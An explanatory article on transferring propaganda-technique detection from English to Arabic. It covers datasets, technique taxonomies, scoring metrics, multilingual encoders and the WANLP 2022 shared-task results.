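# Cross-lingual transfer in propaganda detection: from English to Arabic and other languages

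## What propaganda detection asks a model to do

Propaganda detection is a natural language processing task. Given a news article, a tweet or the text of a meme, a program has to find the rhetorical devices that propagandists use, or at least report whether there are any. Most of the text labelled for this task is in English, so researchers have asked whether a model trained on English examples can also detect propaganda in Arabic and other languages with few labelled examples. Most of the models are encoders with a small classifier attached. Encoders are neural networks, such as BERT, that turn text into vectors (lists of numbers).

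Work in this field usually starts from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis's 1938 definition of propaganda as opinion or action deliberately designed to influence the opinions or actions of others towards predetermined ends. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño et al., 2020) quotes this definition but sets it aside in practice, because it is too broad to tell an annotator which words in an article to mark. SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in which teams build systems for the same data. The 2020 organisers defined their target through propaganda techniques, which are rhetorical devices such as loaded language or name calling, and included only those that a reader can recognise from the article alone. They left out card stacking, the selective use of facts, because detecting it requires comparing the article with other sources.

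A text then counts as propaganda if it contains at least one technique. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) states this rule for its collection of Arabic and English texts. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing who wrote the text, why they wrote it, or whether it is true. The annotation manual *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) warns against confusing the task with fact-checking, since a true claim can still use a technique. A lie in neutral prose would go unmarked, and an angry letter about road repairs might well count as propaganda. Perhaps for this reason, some datasets use the term "persuasion techniques" for the same thing.

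### Three tasks on one sentence

Take an invented sentence: "Those spineless traitors have butchered the parks budget."

In binary detection, the model receives the sentence and returns yes or no; here the right answer is yes. In technique classification, the model must name every technique present, here name calling and loaded language. This is a multi-label task, meaning a text can have several correct labels or none. In span detection, the model must also return the exact stretch of words where each technique occurs, here "spineless traitors" for name calling and "butchered" for loaded language.

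If the spans where a text uses propaganda techniques are labeled, the list of techniques follows from them, and any text with at least one technique contains propaganda. The techniques and spans can't be recovered from a yes-or-no answer, nor the spans from a list of techniques. A model can even answer yes correctly based on the topic alone, with no sign of this in its answer.

Where a span begins and ends is partly a matter of convention. In their manual, Piskorski and colleagues tell annotators to mark the shortest stretch of text that triggers the technique. In "Russian invasion of Ukraine", annotators should mark only "Russian invasion" as loaded language, because "of Ukraine" adds no emotional charge. Spans may also overlap, so an annotator could reasonably mark "spineless traitors" a second time, as loaded language.

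### From outlet labels to marked spans

Earlier researchers mostly labelled whole articles, which they did easily by giving each article the label of the outlet that published it. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, explain that these labels are noisy because propagandistic outlets occasionally publish neutral articles to gain credibility, and respected outlets sometimes publish articles that push an agenda.

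Poor performance on new outlets was a worse problem than noise. In 2017 Hannah Rashkin and colleagues trained a classifier on short word sequences from articles labeled by outlet, and its performance dropped sharply on articles from outlets that were not in the training data. Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues (2019), in *Proppy*, suspected that word features capture an article's topic and source rather than its propaganda. They collected 51,000 articles, recorded the outlet of each, and tested only on outlets absent from training. Features of writing style, such as short character sequences, did better there than word sequences, which fits that suspicion. This matters for transfer between languages because a model that has learned to recognize a few American websites would not help detect propaganda in an Arabic newspaper.

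Da San Martino and colleagues published the Propaganda Techniques Corpus in 2019. It contains 451 English news articles from 48 outlets, about 350,000 words, and 372 of the articles come from outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as propagandistic. Professional annotators marked 7,485 spans. Two of them read each article separately and then settled their differences with a third person, which was necessary because they agreed poorly when working alone. Loaded language (2,547 spans) and name calling (1,294) together make up just over half of the spans, while straw man has only 15.

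Marked spans make it much harder for a model to succeed by recognising the outlet. This is still possible, because the organisers of the 2020 competition took the 90 test articles they added from the same outlets as the training articles.

### How 18 techniques became 14, 20 and 23

The 2019 list had 18 techniques, seven of them with fewer than a hundred instances each. For the 2020 competition, Da San Martino and colleagues merged straw man and red herring with whataboutism, merged bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum, and dropped deliberate vagueness, which left 14. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) covered memes instead of news. It restored the separate labels and added smears and glittering generalities (virtue words such as "freedom"), for 20 techniques in text and two more that occur only in images. *Overview of the WANLP 2022 Shared Task on Propaganda Detection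 in Arabic* (Alam, Mubarak and colleagues, 2022) used the 20 text techniques for the first Arabic dataset.

Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) introduced the list of 23 techniques in *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News*, for which they annotated 1,612 articles in six European languages. They sorted the techniques into six groups and renamed several. For example, reductio ad Hitlerum became guilt by association, and bandwagon became appeal to popularity. They also split whataboutism, which had covered both changing the subject and accusing an opponent of hypocrisy, and gave the accusation its own label.

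| Group | What it consists of | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | An attack on a person, group or object in place of an argument about the topic | Casting doubt, questioning the reputation, name calling (or labelling), appeal to hypocrisy, guilt by association |
| Justification | A statement with an appeal to support it | Flag waving, appeals to authority, popularity, values, and fear or prejudice |
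| Simplification | A problem made to look simpler than it is, in its causes, consequences or choices | Causal oversimplification, consequential oversimplification, false dilemma or no choice |
| Distraction | A shift of attention away from the topic | Straw man, red herring, whataboutism |
| Call | Encouragement to act or think in a certain way | Slogans, conversation killer, appeal to time |
| Manipulative wording | Emotive, vague or exaggerated language | Loaded language, obfuscation or vagueness, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition |

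Newer lists of techniques do not always replace older ones. *BCAmirs at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (2024), a paper from one of the teams in a later meme competition, still describes 20 techniques for text. *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy*, written for a competition on Slavic languages, adds false equivalence and appeal to pity to the 23, making 25. A mismatch between lists can hurt transfer independently of any difference in language. Smears are the third most common technique in the Arabic test tweets of 2022, but the English corpus of 2019 has no such label, so a model trained only on that corpus cannot label any of them correctly.

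A few techniques account for most of the results in the transfer experiments. Loaded language uses words with a strong emotional charge, good or bad. Name calling labels a person or group, as an insult or as praise. Exaggeration or minimisation makes something look bigger or smaller than it is, as when a speaker passes off an insult as a joke. Doubt and smears are similar, but the manual by Piskorski and colleagues separates them by target. Casting doubt questions somebody's competence or credibility ("Is he ready to be the Mayor?"), whereas questioning the reputation, the newer name for a smear, attacks moral character. An appeal to fear or prejudice builds support for an idea by making the alternative frightening.

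These techniques differ a good deal in form. In the 2019 corpus, the average span of loaded language is 24 characters long, or two or three words, while the average span of doubt is 123 characters, often a whole sentence. A model may be able to recognize loaded language from vocabulary, but to recognize doubt it needs something closer to the sentence's meaning.

### How the scores work

Precision is the share of a model's answers that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

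Two common scores summarize performance across many techniques. Micro-F1 pools the answers for all techniques and computes F1 once. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each technique and takes the plain average, so a technique with five instances counts as much as one with five hundred.

Suppose a test set has 100 tweets with one technique each, and a model outputs "loaded language" for every tweet.

| Technique | Tweets that have it | Model's answers | Correct | F1 |
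|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 70 | 100 | 70 | 0.82 |
| Name calling | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubt | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slogans | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Appeal to fear | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gets 70 of its 100 answers right and finds 70 of the 100 labels in the data, so precision, recall and micro-F1 are all 0.70, even though it ignores its input. Its F1 is 0.82 on the one technique it predicts and zero on the other four, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.16. If the other 30 labels were spread over nineteen techniques instead of four, micro-F1 would stay at 0.70 but macro-F1 would fall to 0.04. Macro-F1 scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different label lists, and a high micro-F1 on a lopsided dataset may mean very little.

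Real systems come close to this. In the ranking that Alam and colleagues published for the Arabic tweets, three teams tied for third place with 0.602 on micro-F1, the official measure. Two of them had a macro-F1 of 0.068, while the other had 0.177 and was clearly better across the range of techniques.

Spans need a different treatment, because a model that marks "traitors" where the annotators marked "spineless traitors" is partly right. Da San Martino and colleagues introduced an F1 that gives credit for the overlap in characters, provided that the technique is correct. For precision, the credit for each predicted span is the length of the overlap divided by the length of the prediction, and precision is the average credit over all predictions. For recall, the divisor is the length of the true span, and the average runs over all true spans. (The account of the 2020 competition prints the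 two lengths the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose a model labels "traitors" in the invented sentence as name calling and "have butchered" as loaded language. All 8 characters of "traitors" fall inside the true span of 18, so its precision is 8/8 and its recall is 8/18. "Have butchered" has 14 characters, of which 9 belong to the true span "butchered", so its precision is 9/14 and its recall is 9/9. Average precision is 0.82 and average recall is 0.72, which gives an F1 of 0.77. The F1 would be zero if the metric counted only exact boundary matches, or if the model had swapped the two technique names.

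Not every competition uses this formula. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Persuasion Techniques*, give full credit when a prediction covers at least half of the true span and is at most twice as long. "Have butchered" would count as a perfect match under this rule, so span scores from the two schemes can't be compared directly.

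Scores are modest even without transfer, when models are both trained and tested on English. In the 2019 study, the best BERT-based networks reached an F1 of 61 out of 100 at deciding whether a sentence contains propaganda, compared with 39 for a program that always answers yes. At finding the specific spans that contain propaganda, they reached 39, or 23 when they also had to identify the technique.

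### What makes Arabic low-resource

Arabic was low-resource for propaganda detection because little Arabic text had been annotated with propaganda techniques. Raw text, which is all that pretraining an encoder requires, was plentiful enough for researchers to pretrain encoders such as AraBERT and MARBERT mainly on Arabic. AraBERT was the most popular choice among the teams in 2022. When Alam and colleagues prepared their 930 annotated tweets, they wrote that "there was no prior work on Arabic".

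Such labels take a lot of work in any language. Labelling the 451 English articles took 395 hours. Da San Martino and colleagues decided against crowdsourcing, partly because the techniques take time to learn, and partly because ordinary annotators in their trials tended not to see propaganda in texts they agreed with. A new language therefore needs trained annotators who are fluent in it, which makes reusing the English labels look attractive. The shortage of labels has since eased for Arabic. The collection that Kmainasi and colleagues describe in 2026 has 21,097 annotated texts.

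## How an encoder can learn a task in English and apply it in Arabic

Researchers train an encoder in two stages, so "trained on English" can mean two different things. In pretraining, the encoder processes huge amounts of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, researchers attach a small classifier and continue training on labelled examples of one task. Researchers pretrained the original BERT only on English text, but they pretrained the multilingual encoders mBERT (multilingual BERT) and XLM-R on text in about a hundred languages, including Arabic. They can then fine-tune these multilingual encoders on labelled English examples alone.

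Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, compared English BERT with mBERT at finding the names of people, places and organisations. They fine-tuned each encoder on one language and tested it on another, for every pair among 16 languages, including Arabic. English BERT's F1 was near zero when the two languages used different scripts, while mBERT scored between 40 and 70 even for pairs with almost no vocabulary in common. English BERT did well on Dutch and Spanish when it was fine-tuned and tested on the same language, so it could learn from foreign text in Latin letters but lacked a connection between languages.

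An encoder trained only on English can be connected to a second language afterwards. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019) starts from an English-only transformer, freezes its layers, and learns new input vectors for the second language's vocabulary from raw text in that language. The model is then fine-tuned on labelled English examples, and swapping in the second language's input vectors lets it do the task in that language. It performed about as well as encoders pretrained on many languages at once. So an encoder needs raw Arabic text at some point, but not necessarily at the same time as the English.

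### Masked words and a shared vocabulary

Pretraining is a fill-in-the-blank exercise. A tokeniser cuts the text into subword pieces, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into fragments. In BERT, the training program picks 15% of the pieces. It replaces most of these with a mask symbol and some with random pieces, and leaves the rest unchanged. The encoder predicts the original pieces from the words on both sides, and the program adjusts the encoder's weights slightly after each error.

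mBERT and XLM-R do this with one set of weights and one vocabulary for all their languages. As Pires and colleagues point out, mBERT's input has no marker for the language, and nothing in the training explicitly pushes translations towards similar vectors.

To train XLM-R, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, collected 300.8 GiB of English web text and 28.0 GiB of Arabic. To keep English from dominating the training data, they sampled each language with a probability proportional to its share of the text raised to the power 0.3. As a result, the model sees English only about twice as often as Arabic, although the collection has 10.7 times as much English text (10.7^0.3 ≈ 2).

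One plausible reason an Arabic sentence and its English translation get similar vectors is that words with the same meaning appear in similar contexts. The Arabic word for "parliament", like the English one, tends to occur near the words for "vote" and "minister", and reusing one set of patterns takes less of the network's capacity than storing a separate set for each language. But *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) describes the mechanism as still not fully understood.

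Pires and colleagues measured how similar mBERT's representations are across languages. They ran 5,000 pairs of translated sentences through the model without fine-tuning and averaged the vectors of each sentence's pieces. They then computed the average difference between the English and German vectors, added it to each English vector, and looked up the nearest German sentence. In all but the lowest layers, this was the correct translation more than half the time. The results were similar for English and Russian and for Urdu and Hindi. The languages in each pair therefore occupy separate regions of the vector space, but the regions have a similar layout.

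### One Arabic sentence, step by step

*IITD at the WANLP 2022 Shared Task* (Mittal and Nakov, 2022) describes a typical system for identifying the propaganda techniques in a text such as the invented sentence *ha'ula' al-khawana dammaru al-bilad*, "these traitors destroyed the country". Mittal and Nakov fine-tuned their system on Arabic tweets, but the steps are the same if the labelled text is in English.

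1. The tokeniser cuts the sentence into pieces and puts a special marker in front. *Al-khawana*, "the traitors", might become the article *al-* and one or two further pieces.
2. XLM-R turns each piece into a vector and passes the vectors through its layers. In every layer, each vector takes in information from the others, so the vector for "destroyed" comes to reflect who destroyed what.
3. The classifier takes the final vector of the marker, *h*, which stands for the whole sentence. For each technique *k* it computes a score, w_k · h + b_k, and converts the score *z* into a probability with the function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).
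4. The system outputs every technique with a probability of at least 0.5. If there is none, it outputs "no technique".

With English fine-tuning, the weights w_k and b_k come entirely from English examples. They work for an Arabic sentence only to the extent that its vector *h* is close to that of its English translation. If the Arabic vector differs from the English one by *d*, the score changes by w_k · d. Suppose the English sentence scores 1.0 for name calling, a probability of 0.73, and the difference lowers the score by 1.5. The Arabic sentence then has a probability of 0.38, and the system misses the technique.

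If *d* were about the same for every Arabic sentence, the system would still rank Arabic sentences in the right order, but its threshold would be too high. Lowering the threshold would fix this, but working out by how much requires some labelled Arabic examples. Fine-tuning on English examples may also make transfer worse, because it changes the encoder and nothing in those examples keeps the Arabic vectors aligned with the English ones.

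For span detection, the classifier labels every piece instead of the whole sentence, so the vectors of individual words have to match across languages. This is a stricter requirement than matching the vectors of whole sentences.

### mBERT, XLM-R and AraBERT

The three encoders differ greatly in how much of their capacity goes to Arabic. The figures below come from *ARBERT & MARBERT* (Abdul-Mageed, Elmadany and Nagoudi, 2021), which introduced MARBERT because existing encoders had been trained on little dialectal Arabic.

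| Encoder | Pretraining text | Arabic tokens | Arabic pieces in vocabulary | Variety of Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Wikipedia, 104 languages | 153 million | 5,000 of 110,000 | Standard |
| XLM-R | Web pages, 100 languages | 2.9 billion | 14,000 of 250,000 | Mostly standard |
| AraBERT | Mainly Arabic news | 2.5 billion | 60,000 of 64,000 | Standard |
| MARBERT | One billion Arabic tweets | 15.6 billion | 100,000 of 100,000 | Standard and dialects |

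XLM-R was trained on slightly more Arabic text than AraBERT, but its vocabulary has less than a quarter as many Arabic pieces, so it has to cut Arabic words into more fragments. A small vocabulary is a problem for Arabic because the language attaches articles, conjunctions, prepositions and pronouns to words. Antoun, Baly and Hajj (2020), in *AraBERT*, give the example of *kitab* ("book") and *al-kitab* ("the book"), which would each need their own entry. AraBERT v1 therefore uses a program called Farasa to split off prefixes and suffixes before tokenisation, while v0.1 does not. Of the later versions, v2 includes this step and v0.2 does not, according to *A generative-informed neuro-symbolic framework for syntactic ambiguity resolution* (2026).

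Antoun and colleagues found that v1, which splits affixes from stems, did slightly better than v0.1 on most of their sentiment datasets but worse at finding names, with an F1 of 81.9 against 84.2. They attribute the lower score to the labels, because the tag for the start of a name often landed on an affix instead of the stem. Labels for propaganda spans could be misplaced in the same way.

Both versions beat mBERT on sentiment, by 12 points on one set of tweets and by less than one point on hotel reviews. But Abdul-Mageed and colleagues found that the multilingual XLM-R outperformed AraBERT on most of their Arabic tasks. AraBERT also can't use labelled English examples directly, because its pretraining text contained only scattered Latin-script words. It needs training examples in Arabic, whether original or translated.

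### What makes transfer work

Pires and colleagues suggested that transfer begins with pieces of text that occur in every language, such as numbers and web addresses. Each piece must have the same vector in every language, and it might pull the words around it into a common space. K, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* by shifting every character of the English Wikipedia to an unused code. The resulting language, "Fake-English", kept the grammar and meaning of English but shared no characters with any other language. They then pretrained small BERT models on two languages each, pairing either real or fake English with Spanish, Hindi or Russian.

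The main test was XNLI, a benchmark in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Random guessing scores about 33%. With real English, the models scored 72.3% on Spanish, 60.1% on Hindi and 66.4% on Russian. With Fake-English, the scores fell by only 1.4, 0.5 and 0.7 points. Shared pieces therefore contribute little, which is encouraging for Arabic because it shares few with English.

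Structure mattered much more. When K and colleagues thoroughly shuffled the words of each sentence during pretraining, XNLI accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% for Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% for Hindi. The F1 score for finding names in Hindi fell from 62.9 to 2.9. When they replaced the second language's text with random words that kept only the original frequencies, XNLI accuracy dropped to between 34% and 36%, hardly better than guessing. The encoder seems to match languages by the way words combine. The larger drop in name finding also suggests that marking words depends on this match more than judging sentences does. However, K and colleagues didn't test Arabic, and their models covered two languages instead of a hundred.

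In *From Zero to Hero*, Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) asked which languages lose the most performance when mBERT and XLM-R are fine-tuned on English. They correlated the scores for each language with its similarity to English and with the amount of raw text it had in pretraining. On XNLI, XLM-R's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with syntactic similarity and 0.70 with the amount of text. For mBERT, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.77. On question answering, the amount of text had the stronger correlation for both encoders.

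Lauscher and colleagues concluded that the amount of pretraining text in the target language is crucial for tasks that require understanding. In their XNLI results, however, syntactic similarity to English matters at least as much. The two factors are hard to separate with only 14 target languages, since languages close to English also tend to have more text. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025), which studied tasks that depend on word senses, found the same overlap, but transfer was more strongly and consistently linked to the amount of text. Both factors would make transfer to Arabic harder than to Spanish, since Arabic is further from English than Spanish or German is, and XLM-R was trained on about half as much Arabic text as Spanish.

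### How much is lost between English and Arabic

The XNLI scores of mBERT and XLM-R date from 2019, and much larger text-generating models have since displaced encoders in most of the field. These scores are still a useful baseline because the propaganda experiments use the same encoders. In each row below, the model was fine-tuned on English and tested on both English and Arabic. Conneau and colleagues reported the 2019 figures, and Marone, Weller and colleagues reported the 2025 figures in *mmBERT*.

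| Encoder | Year | English | Arabic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 2019 | 82.1 | 64.9 | 17.2 |
| XLM-R base | 2019 | 85.8 | 73.8 | 12.0 |
| XLM-R large | 2019 | 89.1 | 79.8 | 9.3 |
| EuroBERT, 210 million parameters | 2025 | 84.7 | 66.8 | 17.9 |
| mmBERT small | 2025 | 85.8 | 71.4 | 14.4 |
| mmBERT base | 2025 | 85.9 | 74.5 | 11.4 |

The newer encoders have hardly narrowed the gap. mmBERT base was trained on 3 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages, but it scores only 0.7 points higher than XLM-R base on Arabic. The true gain may be a little larger, because XLM-R base averaged 74.6 across languages when Marone and colleagues ran it, compared with 76.2 in the original paper. XLM-R large still scores well above both, with 550 million parameters to mmBERT base's 307 million.

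A larger model helps partly because languages compete for its capacity. Conneau and colleagues found that a model of fixed size fell from 71.8% to 67.7% on XNLI when the number of languages rose from 7 to 100, an effect they call the curse of multilinguality. Yet the small EuroBERT covers only 15 languages, including Arabic, and does worse on Arabic than mmBERT small. For propaganda detection, the 2025 encoders do have the advantage of accepting longer texts. *EuroBERT* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) reports that its models accept 8,192 tokens at once, as mmBERT does, which is enough for a whole news article, whereas XLM-R stops at 512.

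Performance drops more on tasks that require the model to identify exact stretches of text. On a benchmark where the model has to mark the answer to a question in a passage, XLM-R large's F1 fell from 80.6 in English to 63.1 in Arabic, almost twice its loss on XNLI. Detecting propaganda spans is more like this task than like XNLI.

XNLI is also an easy test in one respect. Professional translators produced its Arabic test set from English, so the topics, style and correct answers are the same in both languages. An English news corpus and a set of Arabic tweets differ in all of these.

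### Four routes from English labels to Arabic text

The simplest route is zero-shot transfer, which means fine-tuning a multilingual encoder on English labels and running it on Arabic. It needs no translation and no Arabic labels, but it loses accuracy when the encoder's vectors for the two languages don't match well. Strictly speaking, it also rules out using Arabic labels to choose between versions of the model. Conneau and colleagues admit that their XNLI results aren't fully zero-shot, because they chose their models on validation data that included the target languages.

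In the translate-test method, a translation program turns each Arabic text into English, and an English-only encoder classifies the result. The English encoder RoBERTa reached 76.6% on the translated Arabic part of XNLI, compared with 91.3% on the English original. The same model processes English in both cases, so the loss of almost 15 points comes from translation. The translate-test score was still far better than mBERT's zero-shot score of 64.9%, but XLM-R large did better without any translation.

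Translation is particularly risky for propaganda detection because an accurate translation can keep the facts but lose the emotional force. An Arabic insult may become a mild English adjective, leaving the classifier nothing to detect. If the task requires identifying spans, the system also has to map each one from the English translation back to the Arabic original.

In translate-train, researchers instead translate the labelled English training examples into Arabic once and fine-tune on the result, so they can use an Arabic encoder such as AraBERT. In Conneau and colleagues' comparison, XLM, the predecessor of XLM-R, improved from 68.4% to 71.2% on Arabic XNLI when an Arabic translation replaced the English training data. But a translation that loses the force of the original makes the labels less accurate. If the program translates "butchered the parks budget" as the Arabic for "reduced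 the parks budget", the label for loaded language ends up on a neutral verb, and the model learns from a false example.

A label for a whole sentence carries over to the translation unchanged, but a span needs label projection. Mittal and Nakov translated the English corpus into Arabic with Google Translate and projected the spans with a word-alignment program called awesome-align. Gajo, Giordano and Barrón-Cedeño (2024), in *UniBO at CheckThat! 2024*, explain their own version in more detail, for six European languages:

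1. A translation model translates each English sentence.
2. The program puts a rare symbol on either side of the labelled English words and gives both sentences to an encoder fine-tuned for word alignment.
3. The encoder predicts where the matching words begin and end in the translation.
4. The program copies the label to that stretch and tags each word as the beginning of a span, the inside of one, or neither.

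An error in the translation or the alignment shifts the label's boundaries or puts the label on the wrong words. Even with a perfect aligner, the method returns one continuous stretch, so when the translation scatters a phrase over the sentence, the label must either include the words in between or leave out part of the phrase. A smaller problem in Arabic is that "and the traitors" is a single written word, *wal-khawana*, so a projected label for "traitors" will usually cover all of it.

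Joint training fine-tunes one multilingual encoder on labelled data in several languages at once. The data can be original, translated or both. Gajo and colleagues combined 59,908 annotator-labelled sentences in six languages with 147,084 projected ones. Conneau and colleagues trained XLM-R on XNLI's English examples and their translations into 14 languages, which raised its Arabic score from 73.8% to 77.3% for the base model and from 79.8% to 83.1% for the large one.

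Adding original labels in the target language can work much better than training on English labels alone. In named entity recognition, XLM-R large averaged an F1 of 80.9 across English, Dutch, Spanish and German when trained only on English labels, and 89.4 when trained on labels in all four. Separate models for each language averaged 90.2, so sharing one model slightly lowered the score. The loss could be larger for propaganda, because the datasets often differ in their technique lists and kinds of text, and a large English corpus may outweigh a few hundred Arabic tweets.

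Lauscher and colleagues tried to remedy such an imbalance by fine-tuning on English first and then on a few examples in the target language. With 1,000 target-language examples, mBERT averaged 68.2% on XNLI, compared with 65.9% for zero-shot transfer and 40.2% without the English stage. Most of the model's ability on the task came from English. In name finding, the English stage did not help with that many examples, as mBERT scored 89.3 with it and 89.8 without it.

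## An English news corpus applied to Arabic tweets, 2022

The first Arabic text with labelled propaganda techniques appeared in 2022, for a competition at WANLP, a workshop on Arabic language processing. Two of the leading teams tried to supplement it with the much larger English corpus of news articles. Mittal and Nakov found that the English data did not improve their results and sometimes made them worse. The winning team, however, trained its system on a translation of the same kind of data.

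### The tweets and the ranking

Alam and colleagues took the tweets from the two leading news outlets in each Arab country, such as Al Jazeera in Qatar, and from five international broadcasters, such as BBC Arabic and Russia Today. They drew 100 random tweets from each outlet and sampled 930 of these for annotation. Three annotators marked each tweet independently, then discussed every marked span with a fourth person to agree on the final labels. The teams received 504 tweets for training, 52 for development and 51 for trial runs (a set called dev_test). The organisers ranked the teams on the remaining 323.

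Annotators marked at least one propaganda technique in 409 of the 504 training tweets. Loaded language and name calling make up two thirds of the marked spans in the training tweets and three quarters in the test tweets. Three of the 20 techniques (bandwagon, straw man and reductio ad Hitlerum) never occur in the training tweets, and eight others occur fewer than ten times each.

Fourteen teams submitted systems for naming the techniques in each tweet, and three of them also submitted systems for finding the spans. The team NGU_CNLP won at naming techniques, with a system that Samir, Soliman and colleagues (2022) describe in *NGU_CNLP at WANLP 2022 Shared Task*. Mittal and Nakov, competing as IITD, came second at both tasks. Attieh and Hassan (2022) built the best span system, which they describe in *Pythoneers at WANLP 2022 Shared Task*. They used AraBERT with a final layer that takes the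 labels of neighbouring words into account, and trained it only on the Arabic tweets.

| System | English data in the submitted system | Techniques, micro-F1 | Techniques, macro-F1 | Spans, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGU_CNLP | Yes, translated | 64.9 | 18.5 | 23.2 |
| IITD | No | 60.9 | 18.3 | 35.5 |
| Pythoneers | No | 60.2 | 17.7 | 39.6 |
| The same two techniques for every tweet | No | 60.2 | 6.8 | – |
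| Random answers | No | 7.9 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

A program that gave every tweet the same two labels could have tied for third place at naming techniques. Attieh and Hassan count 223 test tweets with loaded language, 142 with name calling, and 566 labels in total, including "no technique" as a label. A program that output loaded language and name calling for all 323 tweets would give 646 answers, of which 365 would be right. Its micro-F1 would be 2 × 365 / (646 + 566), or 60.2, and its macro-F1 over the 21 labels would be 6.8. Two of the three teams in third place had exactly these scores, so their systems probably gave this answer or something very close to it. Mittal and Nakov's XLM-R system scored only 0.7 points higher on micro-F1, but its macro-F1 shows that it did more than repeat the two most common labels.

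### The multi-granularity network

To detect spans, Mittal and Nakov used a multi-granularity network, a design that Da San Martino and colleagues had developed for English in 2019. One BERT encoder feeds two classifiers. The sentence classifier estimates whether the sentence contains any propaganda, and the token classifier gives every token a score for each technique and for "none". A gate converts the sentence classifier's output into a single weight, *w*, and the network multiplies all the token scores in that sentence by *w*.

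Suppose the only labels are name calling and "none", and the token "traitors" scores 2 for name calling and 1 for "none". Softmax, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, gives name calling a probability of 0.73. If the sentence classifier detects no propaganda and *w* is 0.1, the scores shrink to 0.2 and 0.1, and that probability falls to 0.52.

Name calling still scores highest, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. One version of the gate uses a sigmoid function, so its weight is always positive. As the formula is written, this version must have most of its effect during training, when a small weight also shrinks the corrections the token classifier receives from that sentence. The other version can set the weight to exactly zero, which makes all the labels' scores equal.

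On English articles, the sigmoid gate raised the F1 for spans and techniques from 21.4 with plain BERT to 22.6. Precision rose from 21.5 to 24.4, while recall fell from 21.4 to 21.1.

Mittal and Nakov replaced BERT with mBERT so that the network could process Arabic. The annotators often gave two labels to the same words, but the network gives each token only one, so it misses some correct labels. Samir and colleagues found 53 instances of this double labeling in the training tweets.

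### Six ways of training it

Mittal and Nakov trained this network in six ways to test whether English labels could help, and compared the results on the 51 dev_test tweets, which contain 125 spans. They used the English corpus both in the original and in Arabic translation with projected labels. They also made a smaller version of the translation with only the sentences that contain propaganda. In two of the settings, they trained first on translated text and then on the Arabic tweets.

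| Training data | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic tweets only | 35.5 | 25.7 | 29.8 |
| English corpus (zero-shot) | 53.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Translated corpus | 30.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Translated sentences with propaganda | 34.2 | 10.6 | 16.1 |
| Translated corpus, then Arabic tweets | 21.0 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Translated sentences with propaganda, then Arabic tweets | 30.6 | 28.0 | 29.2 |

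Zero-shot transfer failed almost completely, yet it had the highest precision in the table. Both results make sense if the model made very few predictions. A recall of 1.4% on 125 spans is equivalent to finding fewer than two of them. At 53.1% precision, the model would have reached that recall with only three or four predictions in 51 tweets, or a few more if it marked small parts of long spans. By the same estimate, the model trained on Arabic tweets made about 90 predictions.

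Translating the corpus raised the F1 from 2.8 to 3.4, which Mittal and Nakov take as a sign that the model learns better from Arabic text. But the gain in recall amounts to half a span, and the dev_test set is too small for such a difference to be meaningful. Attieh and Hassan's span system scored 28.0 on dev_test and 39.6 on the 323 test tweets.

Mittal and Nakov (2022) may also have used the 51 tweets to select their models. In their published code, *Multilingual Multi-Granularity Network (mMGN)*, the training command for the span network uses dev_test as its development set, which is used to choose which stage of training to keep. If they did this in all six settings, every score in the table is a little too high, and the zero-shot result isn't strictly zero-shot.

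In their introduction, Mittal and Nakov attribute a loss of 10.2 points to training on the English corpus and then on the Arabic tweets, but in their table that loss (from 29.8 to 19.6) is for the translated corpus. The table has no result for training on untranslated English and then on Arabic.

### News against tweets, or too many neutral sentences?

Mittal and Nakov conclude that the differences between news articles and tweets probably made the transfer ineffective. Tweets contain web addresses, emojis and slang, and are often shorter. They also suggest that the many propaganda-free sentences in the English corpus made the model less likely to predict techniques, which would explain the low recall.

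Their own results give considerable support to the second idea. When they dropped the propaganda-free sentences, F1 rose from 3.4 to 16.1 and recall from 1.8 to 10.6, even though the training text was still translated news. This closed almost half of the gap to the model trained on Arabic tweets.

Propaganda is much more common in the Arabic tweets than in the English articles, which is a case of label shift. About 24% of the sentences in the English test articles contain a propaganda technique, compared with 81% of the Arabic training tweets. The English corpus has about one span for every three sentences, while the tweets have two spans each. Answering "none" in doubtful cases, which is usually right for the English articles, is usually wrong for the tweets.

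The proportion of neutral sentences also matters when the training and test data are both in English. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov, 2019) reports that one team improved its sentence classifier by dropping some of the neutral examples. Another team repeated examples to rebalance the data, which raised recall on articles from a different period than the training articles.

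Some differences between the news articles and the tweets are also smaller than they look. The network was designed to work on individual sentences, and the English sentences average 112.5 characters, compared with 112.6 for the Arabic training tweets. Slang is probably less of a problem than in ordinary tweets, since these tweets all came from news outlets.

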